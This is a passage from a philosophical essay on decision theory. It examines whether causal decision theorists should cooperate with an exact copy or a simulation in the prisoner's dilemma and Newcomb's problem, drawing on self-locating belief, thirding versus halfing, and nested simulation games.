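The result changes if both players have a named-person preference, meaning a preference for what happens to one particular individual, even if one might not be that individual. Suppose both want Ann's payoff to be as high as possible and don't care about the copy's. If the player is Ann, cooperating costs Ann 1. If the player is the copy, cooperating gives Ann 2, since Ann's payoff rises from 0 to 2 if Ann cooperates and from 1 to 3 if Ann defects. Let d be the player's credence that she is the copy. Then

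U(cooperate) − U(defect) = 2d − (1 − d) = 3d − 1

When the credence d is one half, cooperating is better by one half. It is better whenever d is greater than one third, so the argument doesn't depend on the full indifference principle. A player who gave some weight to her memories and was 60 per cent confident that she was Ann should still cooperate. So should a player who followed Weatherson in refusing to settle on an exact probability, as long as every value she took seriously was above one third.

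The table shows how much a player gains by cooperating instead of defecting, while the other player's move stays the same.

| What both players want | If she is Ann | If she is the copy | At a credence of one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best for "me" | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| The best for Ann | −1 | +2 | +½ |
| The best for both, counted equally | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The second row is consistent with CDT. The player treats the other player's move as fixed and counts only the physical effects of her own. She doesn't use the fact that the two of them will choose alike. The copying matters only because it prevents her from knowing which copy she is.

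The argument also works for other payoffs. Suppose cooperating costs the cooperator an amount c and gives the other player an amount g. Someone who wants the best for Ann should then cooperate whenever d is greater than c/(c + g). If d is one half, she should cooperate whenever g is greater than c, which is also when both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Extra copies make no difference if they can't affect Ann's payoff, because they reduce the player's credence of being Ann and her credence of being Ann's opponent in the same proportion. Elga, by contrast, worried that Dr Evil could protect himself by filling his base with hundreds of brains that had his experiences and would be tortured if they surrendered. His opponents could then create thousands more that would be tortured if they didn't surrender.

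However, two people who both want the best for Ann aren't really in a prisoner's dilemma, because their interests don't conflict. They both most want Ann to defect and the copy to cooperate, which would give Ann 3, and they would do that if they knew who they were. They settle for mutual cooperation, which gives her 2, only because neither knows whether they are Ann or the copy.

The distinction between the two preferences is easy to overlook. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) give an agent one utility function that stays the same wherever she turns out to be. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora and considers whether she might be a simulation that Theodora is running. The story describes each twin as self-interested, but a simulated Dorothea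 still judges her act by what the Dorothea outside will get. If her preference were indexical, she would care about what happens to the simulation.

The last row of the table doesn't depend on uncertainty, since a player who counts both payoffs equally should cooperate whichever copy she is. If she instead counts the other player's payoff at a fraction w of her own, cooperating is worth 2w − 1 more than defecting, so she should still cooperate whenever w is greater than one half.

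A player who cooperates with her copy might be unsure which of them she is and want the best for Ann, or she might know exactly who she is and care about them both. An observer couldn't always tell which reason she was acting on. *Against Self-Location* (2024) describes a similar case, in which copies care more about winnings that go to heavier copies. They bet as if each thought she was more likely to be one of the heavy ones, although they don't believe this.

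### What a selfish person's copy would want

Until Monday, Ann never had to distinguish between wanting the best for herself and wanting the best for Ann, because both led her to the same choices. After the copying, the two desires lead to different moves, and it isn't obvious which desire the machine copied.

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, compares identical copies to two nationalists from different countries who both believe in "my country right or wrong". They describe their preferences in the same words but want different countries to win. Similarly, two selfish copies can both think "everything to me!" and disagree about who should get everything. Copies do want the same outcomes if they are altruists who count everyone's wellbeing, or if they are devoted to a single cause, such as making as many paperclips as possible. A player who wants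 the best for Ann, whether or not she is Ann, is more like someone devoted to a cause, in this case Ann's welfare, than like a selfish person.

The Dr Evil story also suggests that ordinary selfishness is indexical. Suppose Dr Evil wanted only the best for the man on the moon. He would ignore the threat, because surrendering would mean giving up his plans if he is that man, and would do nothing for that man if he is the duplicate. Elga's Dr Evil surrenders because he is afraid that he himself will be tortured. Ann would defect if she had that kind of preference. The kind that would make her cooperate would lead Dr Evil to refuse to surrender.

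If the copy had the named-person preference and found out that she was the copy, she would still want Ann to have everything, and would hand over her own winnings if she could. Few selfish people would react that way.

Armstrong thinks that selfishness is harder to define than altruism, and shows this with a bet. A fair coin decides how many of two otherwise identical women, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, will exist. After heads only one of them exists, and she is equally likely to be either. After tails both exist. Each woman who exists can pay £x for a coupon that is worth £1 if the coin landed tails. In Armstrong's terms, a physically selfish Sleeping Beauty cares only about Sleeping Beauty, so it doesn't matter to her if Snow White exists alone and loses money. A psychologically selfish one cares about whichever woman exists after heads, because that woman is psychologically identical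 to her, but after tails she cares only about herself. The coupon's value to each is

Physically selfish: ¼(−x) + ¼(0) + ½(1 − x) = ½ − ¾x

Psychologically selfish: ¼(−x) + ¼(−x) + ½(1 − x) = ½ − x

So one kind of selfish person will pay up to about 67p for the coupon, and the other only up to 50p. This difference disappears in the twin dilemma because both players exist for certain, and when both exist, neither kind of selfish person cares about the other player.

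Armstrong still wants selfish copies to act on the fact that they will choose alike. He proposes that they should make the same decision in any two situations that offer the same possible joint outcomes, and he admits that a causal decision theorist could object. He answers that selfish agents would all benefit if everybody followed this rule, so they can think of it as a deal. He also imagines a mystical brand that compels anyone who bears it to cooperate with everyone else who bears it. He writes that a player should refuse the brand from a causal point of view, though a common ancestor of the two players would want both to take it. Ann on Monday is such an ancestor, so she has reason to take the brand before she is copied, but her copies have no reason to take it afterward, as with the pill discussed earlier.

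A defender of cooperation can also object that hardly anyone is that narrowly selfish. Armstrong points out that even a selfish agent must value future versions of herself that are close enough to her, since otherwise she could hardly count as an agent. An exact copy seems at least as close to her as those future selves are.

Whether that matters depends on why people care about their future selves. Ann may care about tomorrow's Ann because she will become that person. That reason doesn't extend to the copy, since neither of them will become the other, even though Ann on Monday could have regarded both as her future selves. If Ann cares about tomorrow's Ann only because the two are so alike, she has at least as much reason to care about the copy, who is more like her now than tomorrow's Ann will be. She should then cooperate, but so should anyone else who cared that much about another player,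 under any decision theory, because the payoff table would no longer describe what they wanted.

### Players who can tell themselves apart

Critics of CDT think it is foolish to defect against an exact copy even if one is entirely selfish in the indexical sense. The appeal to identity doesn't meet this objection, because uncertainty about which copy one is makes no difference to selfish players. A causalist who replies that the players ought to care about each other is objecting to their preferences, but a decision theory is supposed to be a guide to pursuing whatever one wants.

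The critics also describe players who know which one they are. Suppose Ann wears a blue hat and her copy a red one, and hat colour hardly ever affects how either of them decides. They are no longer exact copies, but their choices are still very strongly correlated, so an evidentialist still cooperates. Each player can see her own hat, so her credence that she is the copy is either 0 or 1. If she has an indexical preference, she defects, as before. If both players want the best for Ann, the one in blue defects and the one in red cooperates. Ann then gets 3, but the players no longer choose alike, so the case loses the correlation that the critics wanted to keep.

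In another variant, the people who made the copy changed its values, so that Ann wants to build flourishing societies and the copy wants to make paperclips. Their decisions could still be correlated if both reason in the same way about games of this kind, and each might gain a good deal if both cooperated. But each knows from her own goals which of them she is, and they have no common goal that cooperating would serve.

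A causalist could try to extend the uncertainty to these cases. Cooper and colleagues mention the idea that if an agent believes something will act exactly as she does, perhaps she should treat it as an exact copy of herself, whatever it is made of. This may be reasonable when she has no evidence against being that thing. But a player who can see that her hat is blue would then have to take seriously the possibility that it is red.

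### One chooser in two bodies

Some supporters of functional decision theory and related theories reject the question of which copy the player is. They think a person is a pattern rather than a particular piece of matter, so "I" refers to both bodies as long as the two have the same pattern and experiences.

Some proponents of cooperation compare the player's situation to a quantum coin toss. On an interpretation of quantum mechanics in which both results occur, someone about to look at the coin will become two people, one who sees heads and one who sees tails. Before she looks, she isn't already one or the other. Similarly, they argue, once the player knows all the physical facts about the two rooms, she has nothing further to find out about which room she is in, and both of the hands that reach for the button are hers.

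This view replaces the indifference principle, since it leaves nothing to be uncertain about. It also changes the expected gain from cooperating. In the twin dilemma, a player who wants the best for Ann and has a credence of one half expects to gain Ann one half by cooperating. A single chooser who acted in both rooms would cost Ann 1 in one room and give her 2 in the other, a gain of 1. She would not need a named-person preference to cooperate, because each of her bodies would get 2 instead of 1. Cooper and colleagues draw the same kind of distinction for Newcomb's problem. If an agent might be the predictor's simulation, she influences only one of the prediction and the real choice. On rival accounts, such as those that treat her as choosing the result of a computation, she influences both.

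Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, considered something like this and rejected it. His double throws a stone whenever he does, but Leslie writes, "I do not throw two stones," since the double's hand throws the second one. If Leslie sees a snake creeping up on his double, he fears the snake that must be creeping up on him, not the one he sees. Each of them runs because of his own fear. Leslie also notes that quasi-causation, unlike true causation, works in both directions, since the double ensures Leslie's throw just as Leslie ensures the double's.

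Leslie assumes that he and his double are two people, which supporters of the one-chooser view deny. But even if there is only one person, it doesn't follow that her act causes both moves. If her act consists of the movements of both hands, the copy's move is part of her act rather than an effect of it. That wouldn't trouble a causalist if the person could choose the pair of movements, because a pair of cooperative moves causes better payoffs than a pair of defections. A person with two hands can choose to press two buttons because one decision in her brain moves both hands. If something changed that decision, both movements would change. One computer could steer two robots by radio in the same way.

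But if two computers run the same program in separate rooms, no event after the copying affects both moves. Engineers might have good reasons to describe the pair as a single controller, but that description wouldn't causally connect the machines.

The one-chooser view can still give a causalist a reason to cooperate, by changing what counts as good for her. The two bodies will soon have different experiences and become two people. If one person made the choice, both are her future selves, and she has the usual reasons to care about them. So even if each movement affects only one move in the game, cooperating takes 1 from one of her future selves and gives 2 to the other. This is the last row of the table again, but now ordinary prudence leads to it, and neither room has to affect the other. However, the player has to accept that she will have two futures, while the usual causalist calculation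 assumes that each player has only one.

The view is harder to apply when the players wear different hats, since they no longer have the same experiences. Its supporters answer that the part of a person that makes simple decisions is much smaller than the whole person, and that both players may have the same part. Two quite different people can then recognise the same game, do the same calculation and both cooperate. But the supporters also say that the shared calculation determines what both people do, and that neither person controls the other. They are now describing a procedure that two people follow rather than one person with two bodies, so they need to explain how a player in one room can choose what the procedure returns.

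The philosopher Susan Hurley treated two players as one agent without relying on any theory of personal identity. She suggests in *Newcomb's problem, prisoners' dilemma, and collective action* that cooperation is attractive because players have collective causal power over agreed outcomes, not because of evidential reasoning. In *The limits of individualism are not the limits of rationality* (2003), she adds that someone can judge acts by their consequences without assuming that the agent is always an individual. Units of agency can overlap, which raises the question of what unit should operate.

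Hurley's proposal needs only ordinary causation. Ann and her copy together can bring about 2 for each of them, and the definition of CDT doesn't require an agent to have only one body. A player who deliberates for the pair compares 2 each with 1 each and cooperates, while a player who deliberates for herself defects. If she asks whether to start deliberating for the pair, the answer depends on whether she is asking for the pair or for herself. As an individual, she would be giving up 1 without causing her copy to do the same. Two people who had discussed the game beforehand might already think of themselves as a pair, and they could have agreed on an outcome. Ann and her copy have never spoken, and if they first hear of the game after the copying, they have had no chance to agree.

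## Being a simulation that settles the other player's move

Suppose that Bob, instead of deliberating, runs a detailed computer simulation of Ann and then does whatever the simulated Ann does. If Ann can't rule out being the simulation, her choice may cause Bob's move through ordinary physical events.

### The predictor's simulation

Like several of the other arguments, this one began with Newcomb's problem. In November 2005, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson offered it in *Dude, it's like you read my mind* as a way to take the million and still believe that the future doesn't affect the past. He imagines a player who remembers a summer camp, counts the letters in three names from that memory, gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. To foresee that choice, a predictor would have to reproduce almost everything in her head. Aaronson calls the task "you-complete", meaning that anyone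 who could do it could predict everything else about her too. He concludes that such a predictor must be running a copy of her, so she can't know whether she is the person in front of the boxes or the copy, and she should take one box.

The statistician Radford Neal gave the same argument in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). He had written a paper on it twenty years earlier, which the journal *Mind* rejected, and he credited Aaronson and a blogger called Count Iblis with finding it independently. Parts of the argument were older still, since Lewis had treated a replica of the player as the best way to predict her choice. Neal finds it strange that philosophers could write this without wondering how they knew they weren't the replica.

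Neal also used the idea in 2006 against the story of the friend who can see into the opaque box. If the player is the simulation, her friend may not be there. Neal thinks a friend who is there and understands the situation will advise taking one box. That seems right only if the friend might be simulated too. A friend who knew she was real would know that the player was real, and would still advise taking both boxes.

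Neal now applies the argument to fewer cases. In 2006 he thought that simulation was the only plausible way to predict the choice accurately. In his August 2026 paper he shows how a predictor could do moderately well by sorting people into categories, and he would take both boxes when facing such a predictor. He reserves the simulation argument for predictors who are almost never wrong, such as one who is right 99.99 per cent of the time.

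### How likely she must be to be the simulation

Suppose the player knows that the predictor simulates her, and that she wants the real player to end up with as much money as possible whichever of the two she is. If she is real, taking one box costs the real player $1,000. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million, so the real player gains $1,000,000. Neither option is better in every state, so dominance reasoning no longer applies. At a credence of one half, taking one box is better by

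½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000 = $499,500

Neal points out that this result doesn't depend on how accurate the predictor is. An evidentialist who is nearly certain of the prediction puts the advantage at almost $999,000, because she also treats her choice as evidence about the other player's choice.

A player should take one box even if she is 99 per cent sure that she is real. As with Ann and her copy, she breaks even when her credence that she is the simulation equals the cost divided by the sum of the cost and the gain, which here is 1,000/1,001,000, or 1 in 1,001.

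The same formula applies to the prisoner's dilemma in which Bob plays whatever his simulation of Ann chooses. If Ann is real, she gets 1 less by cooperating than by defecting. If she is the simulation, cooperating makes Bob cooperate, which raises the real Ann's payoff by 2, from 0 to 2 if the real Ann cooperates and from 1 to 3 if the real Ann defects.

| | Newcomb's problem | Prisoner's dilemma |
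|---|---|---|
| Cost if she is real | $1,000 | 1 |
| Gain to the real player if she is the simulation | $1,000,000 | 2 |
| Expected gain at a credence of one half | $499,500 | ½ |
| Break-even credence | 1 in 1,001 | 1 in 3 |

The break-even credence is far higher in the dilemma because the possible gain is only twice the possible loss, while in Newcomb's problem it is a thousand times the loss. A player who was 70 per cent sure of being real would expect to gain $299,300 by taking one box but to lose 0.1 by cooperating. This difference comes entirely from the payoffs. In Neal's own version of the dilemma, defecting earns an extra $1,000 and cooperating gives the other player $1,000,000, so if the other player were simulating her, the break-even credence would again be 1 in 1,001.

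The threshold was also one third when Ann and her copy both wanted the best for Ann. The argument again works only if the preference is for a named person, this time the real Ann.

Unlike the predictor, who wants only to be right, Bob has a payoff of his own, and he gets 1 more by defecting whatever the simulated Ann does. He will follow the simulation only if he has bound himself to do so, or if he is a program that can't do anything else. Suppose Ann thinks he will follow it with probability f and otherwise ignore it. Her expected gain from cooperating if she is the simulation then falls to 2f, and the break-even credence rises to 1/(1 + 2f). If f is one half, the break-even credence is also one half. If she expects him to act on CDT once the simulation has finished, f is zero and she should defect.

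### Why Neal defects in the dilemma

In Neal's version, Alice and Sue are embezzling from their employer. Each has authorised a payment of $1,000,000 to the other, and each learns at the last minute that she could replace it with a payment of $1,000 to herself. Neal thinks both should make the switch, although each would then get $1,000 instead of $1,000,000.

Neal's reason for defecting differs from that of Lewis, who would defect even against a perfect replica. Neal takes one box when the predictor simulates him, but he denies that Sue is such a predictor. If Sue's choice counts as a prediction of Alice's, it is just as much a prediction of what Mary, another embezzler of the same type, would do, because nobody has examined Alice in particular.

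He compares the dilemma to what he calls an impersonal Newcomb problem. The predictor estimates what most people in some population would do, then fills the opaque box for everyone or for no one. An evidentialist who sees herself as typical takes one box, because she treats her own choice as evidence of what the majority would do. But since everyone finds the same amount in the opaque box, people who take both boxes always leave $1,000 richer than those who take one. Likewise, if embezzlers from one population pair up at random, those who cooperate meet the same mix of partners as those who defect, and on average end up $1,000 worse off.

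Neal's section on the dilemma does not consider an exact copy, and his assumption that neither woman knows much about how the other decides rules one out. His reason for calling the dilemma impersonal also doesn't apply to an exact copy, because Alice's copy is a replica of Alice and not of Mary.

Two other passages suggest opposite answers. In one, Neal considers embezzlers from several groups, some more cooperative than others, who are paired only within their own group. Cooperators may then do better on average than defectors, but Neal still tells Alice to defect because she can't control which group she belongs to. Exact copies are the extreme case, in which each pair is its own group. Copies who cooperate always do better than copies who defect, but by the same reasoning Alice should still defect.

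In his discussion of simulation, however, Neal doubts that it is coherent to care about "me" but not about people who resemble me very closely. An exact copy resembles Alice at least as closely as a simulation would. With his payoffs, she should cooperate if she values a dollar for her copy at more than a tenth of a cent for herself. He can tell her to defect only if he stipulates that she has the kind of indifference to her copy that he elsewhere finds bizarre.

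Neal comes closest to discussing an exact copy when he mentions players that are AI programs. A predictor could copy such a program and run the copy on a faster computer with the same inputs. Neal thinks the right choice might be different for a program than for a person. He leaves open whether two computers running the same program on the same inputs would contain two conscious beings or one, and asks the same about a single computer that does every operation twice to catch hardware errors.

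### Whether predicting her requires a conscious simulation

Commenters on Aaronson's post disputed his argument that a good predictor must run a copy of the player. One objected that the predictor only has to foresee which box the player picks, and that simulating a small part of her brain might be enough. Aaronson replied that she could base her choice on any memory or feeling she liked, so a predictor who could always foresee that choice would have to be able to foresee the rest of what she does. Another commenter doubted that people can base their choices on anything they like.

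The first reader also pointed out that if the simulation argument became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether the player knew and accepted it. The more reliably the argument persuades her, the less the predictor needs to simulate her, and if she concludes that he probably hasn't simulated her, she should take both boxes. Neal avoids this problem by assuming that the player knows how the predictor works. In the dilemma, Ann would likewise have to know that Bob simulates her and hasn't just read her views on decision theory.

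Neal also assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of. On this view, a detailed enough simulation of Ann is conscious. If simulations had no experiences, Ann could rule out being one because she has experiences. Neal would then treat the simulation like a prediction from categories and take both boxes.

If the players are programs, the argument may not require them to be conscious. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, point out that a program receives information about its surroundings as a stream of bits, and that an engineer can in principle supply the same bits from a simulation. Programmers already test simple agents in settings they can't distinguish from real use. Someone could build an agent that assigned a probability to being in a test, and that probability would be reasonable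 whether or not the agent had experiences.

### Whether she could tell

The simulated player must also be unable to tell that she is simulated. Aaronson notes that pinching herself won't help, because she and her copy would both do it. But a predictor who simulates a human being must also simulate her surroundings. Neal gives the example of a pencil lead that breaks during a calculation and changes her train of thought, so the simulation would need to include the pencil. He thinks classical physics would allow this in principle. Quantum mechanics forbids perfect copying of an unknown state, and nobody knows whether a coarser copy of a brain would reliably reach the same decision. These difficulties don't arise for a deterministic program in a sealed environment.

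Kovarik and colleagues describe an easy case. Alice and Bob each want to give to a charity if the other does. Each sends a program to a trusted third party, who runs the programs in simulation and then donates whatever the final run specifies. The programs receive only a list of numbers, so they can't distinguish a trial run from the real one. If the programs had to make the donations through their owners' online bank accounts, the third party would have to build convincing replicas of the banks.

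A player who could tell whether she was the simulation would have a better plan. Jeff Erickson, commenting on Aaronson's post, suggested that the simulated player should take one box so that the real player could take both. In the dilemma, the simulated Ann would cooperate and the real Ann would defect and get 3. But the plan requires two players with exactly the same information to choose differently, so neither can carry out her part. Aaronson answered that the real player will take only one box, as the simulated one did.

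### Why a simulation would care about the money

Aaronson repeated the argument in *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, on free will. In the comments, a reader asked what the simulated player would find when she opened the box. Another suggested that the predictor would have what he needed by then and could end the simulation. The simulated player would then get no money, and might stop existing once she had made her choice.

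Aaronson treats the simulated player's concern for the real player's winnings as part of the problem. Neal proposed in 2006 that she might feel sympathy for the real player, or might have planned all along to give the money to charity. The charity version is less open to dispute, since the charity can use the money no matter who secured it. In 2026 he added that she should care because the two have nearly identical thoughts and she is never sure that she isn't the real player. He thinks a purely indexical concern for "me" would undermine itself, because who I am changes from minute to minute, and someone who cared only about "me" would have no reason to care about her own future.

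That reply is inadequate if Ann cares about her own future because she will live through it, since that reason doesn't extend to the simulation any more than it did to the copy. Being unsure whether she is the simulation also doesn't settle what she should want if she is. A player with purely indexical preferences should reason that her choice makes no difference to her if she is the simulation and that she gains by defecting if she is real, so she should defect, and take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

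She doesn't have to be fully devoted to the real player, because a simulation has nothing of its own to lose. Suppose that if she were the simulation, she would care about the real player's payoff only a fraction w as much as she would if she were real. If her credence that she is the simulation is one half, she should take one box whenever w × 1,000,000 is greater than 1,000, so whenever w is above 0.001. In the dilemma, at the same credence, she should cooperate only when 2w is greater than 1, so when w is above one half. Neal argues that it would be bizarre for the simulation to have no sympathy at all for the real player. If he is right, nearly everyone should take one box, but a moderate amount of sympathy still isn't enough to justify cooperating in the dilemma.

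The designer of an artificial agent can choose the preference. Kovarik and colleagues expect that someone who builds an agent to get results in the real world will instruct it to care only about the real world, even when it is in a simulation. Such an agent passes this test with w = 1.

### A copy in the next room

In the usual twin dilemma, nobody simulates anybody. In the whiteboard version from *can you control the past*, each twin can either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand, and each wants money only for itself. Both twins are players who will keep whatever they receive, and neither one's output is a forecast that someone else will act on. If a twin had even a tiny chance of being a simulation of the other player, these payoffs would give it a reason to cooperate.

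The simulation and the parallel copy each make a choice that fixes the move another Ann will face. The simulation has no payoff, so it loses nothing by cooperating, while a parallel copy that cooperates gives up 1. Suppose Ann is 90 per cent confident that she is the simulation. She should then cooperate if, as a simulation, she would care about the real Ann's payoff more than one eighteenth as much as the real Ann does. If she might instead be the parallel copy, she would have to value the other player's payoff more than half as much as her own for cooperating to be her best choice, however confident she was of being the copy.

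A small change would turn the twin case into the simulation case. Suppose an engineer lets the copy run as before but gives its winnings to Bob. The copy does the same computation and has the same effect on Ann's payoff, but it is now only a device for choosing Bob's move. So the argument works better with a simulation than with a twin because a simulation has no interests that compete with the real player's, not because it makes a prediction.

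### Identifying with any accurate prediction

A simulation would be unnecessary if a player should treat anything that acts exactly as she does as a copy of herself. Cooper and colleagues apply this idea to an accurate prediction, so that she might be "an entity in Newcomb's Demon's mind" even if the Demon used some shortcut to predict her choice. She would then take one box, and the worry that a famous argument makes simulation unnecessary would disappear.

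The proposal is hard to accept when the player knows what the shortcut was. Suppose the predictor looked at her course grades last week and wrote "one box" on a card. If she is 50% confident that she is the prediction, she must be 50% confident that her decision now will determine what the card says. But she knows that her grades determined it, and that the card was finished before she began to think. In the original argument, she could doubt that she was real because someone with thoughts just like hers might be inside a computer, but here she knows that nothing involved in the prediction thought about the boxes.

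A defender could reply that the prediction method still takes in facts about the agent's situation and returns a choice, as her own deliberation does. But the defender then has to decide what else the agent could be. If a gene determined whether people smoked, it would match her choice as reliably as a prediction based on a genetic test. The defender would have to explain why she could be the prediction but not the gene. If she could be the gene, she should give up smoking to prevent cancer, which is the conclusion causalists have always held against EDT.

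The proposal adds little to the case of an exact copy. The copy deliberates and has the same evidence as the player, so the player can already suspect that she is the copy without broadening the idea of what she might be.

### When each player simulates the other

If Bob can simulate Ann, Ann might also simulate Bob. But a complete simulation of Bob has to include his simulation of Ann, which includes her simulation of Bob, and so on without end. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed programs that avoid this regress by cooperating outright with some small probability, and otherwise simulating the other program and copying its move. Eventually one of the nested programs cooperates without running a simulation, and each program above it copies that move. In that work the players are the people who submit the programs. The programs don't make choices, so the question of whether they are in a simulation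 doesn't arise for them.

Kovarik and colleagues let the agents inside the simulation choose. Before playing, both real agents watch a joint simulation of their encounter. If the simulated agents have no simulation of their own to watch, the real agents defect in every equilibrium. Having just watched a simulation, the real agents know that they are real and that nobody will respond to what they do. The simulated agents can foresee the defection, so they know that cooperating would achieve nothing.

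The result changes if the simulated agents also watch a simulation, in which the agents watch another, and so on. To stop the regress, the device rejects each request for a simulation with some probability, say 1 per cent. When it does, the agents at that level have to act immediately. Their moves appear on the screen one level up, where the next pair then acts, and this continues until the real agents have seen the moves at every level below them and make their own. Only the real agents' moves determine the payoffs, and by assumption all the agents care only about those payoffs.

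An agent who has watched seven nested simulations knows how many levels are below her but not how many are above. If p is the chance that the device grants a request, her credence that she is real is 1 − p, however many levels she has watched. Suppose everyone follows the rule of cooperating until somebody defects at a lower level, and defecting from then on. If she is real, defecting gets her 1 more. If she is simulated, the agents above will see her defect and will all defect in turn, so the real agents will get 1 each instead of 2. Defecting is therefore worth

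(1 − p) × 1 − p × 1 = 1 − 2p

compared with cooperating, and she should cooperate if p is at least one half. When the device refuses only 1 per cent of requests, defecting has an expected cost of 0.98. The break-even credence of being simulated is one half here, rather than one third, because the real Ann loses less from a simulated defection. When Bob merely copies the simulation, a simulated defection costs her the 2 that his cooperation would have brought. Here she sees the defection too and defects in response, which recovers 1 of the 2.

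Kovarik and colleagues prove that this game is equivalent to an infinitely repeated one. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round, and p to the weight that players give to each round relative to the one before. The players don't have to resemble each other, and neither has to treat her choice as evidence about the other's. They cooperate because someone may be watching and will respond to what they do, so a two-boxer can accept the reasoning.

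The game also has the weaknesses of repeated games. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, even for exact copies, and some equilibria are unfair. One player might insist on defecting against a cooperator whenever the number of nested simulations is divisible by ten, and the other might do best to tolerate this. A fixed limit on the number of simulations rules out cooperation, by the same backward reasoning as in the game of a hundred rounds. An agent who has watched the maximum number of simulations knows that she is real and defects, so the agents at lower levels have no reason to cooperate either.

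Two exact copies in sealed rooms have no such device. Neither copy sees the other's move before choosing, and nobody can watch one copy defect and then make the other defect.

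## When self-locating beliefs lead causal decision theory to the best policy

If Ann knows that Bob will simulate her exactly once, she can give herself even odds of being the simulation. Her credence is harder to determine if Bob might not simulate her. Suppose that Bob's computer simulates Ann with probability 0.6 and then plays whatever the simulated Ann chooses. Otherwise, Bob tosses a fair coin to choose his move. Ann knows this, and she wants the best for the real Ann even if she is the simulation. As before, she should cooperate if her credence that she is the simulation is above one third. Whether her credence should be that high depends on a long-running dispute about self-locating belief.

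### Thirding and halfing

The usual example in this dispute is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Before the second awakening, they make her forget the first, so she can't tell one awakening from another. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Halfers answer one half, because the coin is fair and she was certain to wake either way. Thirders answer one third, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of the awakenings would follow heads.

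Both answers extend to other cases. Under generalised thirding, a player's credence in being at a decision point is proportional to the expected number of times that point occurs:

credence in h = E(occurrences of h) / Σ E(occurrences of h′)

The sum runs over all the decision points she can't tell apart, including h. Under the halfing rule, she gives each possible course of events its ordinary probability, then divides that probability equally among the decision points within it. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, stated both rules under other names. They thought both were reasonable but worked with the first.

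For Ann, the rules give these credences.

| Decision point | Expected occurrences | Thirding | Halfing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real Ann, Bob runs no simulation | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Real Ann, Bob runs a simulation | 0.6 | 0.375 | 0.3 |
| Simulated Ann | 0.6 | 0.375 | 0.3 |

If Ann is a thirder, she expects the real Ann to gain 0.375 × 2 − 0.625 × 1 = 0.125 from cooperating, so she cooperates. If she is a halfer, she expects the gain to be 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1, so she defects.

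Suppose Ann had chosen a policy in advance, knowing that a simulation would follow it too. If she always cooperates, Bob cooperates with probability 0.8 and she gets 1.6 on average. If she always defects, Bob cooperates with probability 0.2 and she gets 1.4. Cooperating is therefore the ex ante optimal policy, meaning the one with the highest expected utility judged before the situation arises, given that copies and predictions follow it. Ann follows this policy if she is a thirder, but not if she is a halfer.

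The agreement also holds for probabilities other than 0.6. If Bob runs the simulation with probability s, cooperating is the better policy whenever s is above one half. A thirder's credence that she is the simulation is s/(1 + s), which passes one third exactly when s passes one half. A halfer's is s/2, which doesn't pass one third until s reaches two thirds, so when s is between one half and two thirds, she defects even though cooperating is the better policy.

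In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer (2017) proved a general result of this kind for additive games, in which the total payoff is the sum of what each choice contributes. In such games, a causalist who is a thirder always maximises her expected payoff as judged beforehand, while one who is a halfer sometimes doesn't. Ann's game is additive because she gets 1, minus 1 if she cooperates, plus 2 if Bob cooperates.

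A halfer's choice can also change with details that make no difference to Ann's prospects. Suppose that Bob always simulates Ann, but one time in five does the opposite of what the simulation chose. He still cooperates with probability 0.8 if her policy is to cooperate and 0.2 if it is to defect. But because the simulation now always runs, halfers and thirders agree that Ann should have a credence of one half in being it. By cooperating, the simulation raises Bob's chance of cooperating by 0.6, which is worth 1.2 to the real Ann, so the expected gain from cooperating is ½ × 1.2 − ½ × 1, or 0.1. The halfer therefore cooperates in this version but not in the earlier one, while the thirder cooperates in both.

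Piccione and Rubinstein found a way to make money from a halfer. At every awakening, someone offers her a bet that pays $1.10 if the coin landed heads and costs her $1 if it landed tails. Because she gives heads a probability of 1/2, each bet looks slightly favourable to her. But she accepts it once after heads and twice after tails, so she has an even chance of winning $1.10 or losing $2. An evidentialist halfer avoids this loss because she treats accepting now as a sign that she accepts at the other awakening too.

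Adopting thirding just because it leads to good bets or to cooperation would be circular. Conitzer warns that a rule for credences can appear to give bad advice for reasons unrelated to the credences, and doubts that his result settles the dispute. Some arguments for thirding don't involve decisions. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, imagines that Beauty dreams. In the dream her credence in heads is one half. When she wakes and takes into account that the researchers have woken her today, it falls below one half. With two further assumptions about her dreaming credences, it falls to one third. The argument uses only principles that Lewisian halfers accept.

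### Ratifiable policies

In an additive game, Ann can work out what her act is worth without knowing what she will do elsewhere, but in most games she can't. A causalist therefore has to ask whether a policy is ratifiable, meaning that CDT recommends no departure from it to someone who expects to follow it elsewhere. To test a policy, the player assumes that she follows it at every other decision point, works out her credences on that assumption, and checks whether she would do better by acting differently just this once.

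Piccione and Rubinstein illustrated the test with an absent-minded driver. He is going home on a highway with two exits that look alike, and when he reaches one, he won't remember whether he has already passed the other. The first exit leads to a disastrous area and is worth 0. The second leads home and is worth 4. If he misses both, he spends the night in a motel, which is worth 1. A driver who always exits gets 0, and one who never exits gets 1. The best policy is to take each exit he reaches with probability 1/3, which is worth 4/3 on average.

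Suppose that he expects to follow this policy and comes to an intersection. He is certain to reach the first one and has a two-thirds chance of reaching the second, so as a thirder he is 60 per cent confident that this is the first. Exiting has an expected value of 0.4 × 4, or 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 if this is the first intersection, because he may still exit at the second, and 1 if this is the second, so its expected value is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1, which is also 1.6. Neither act is better, so he has no reason to depart from the policy, which makes it ratifiable.

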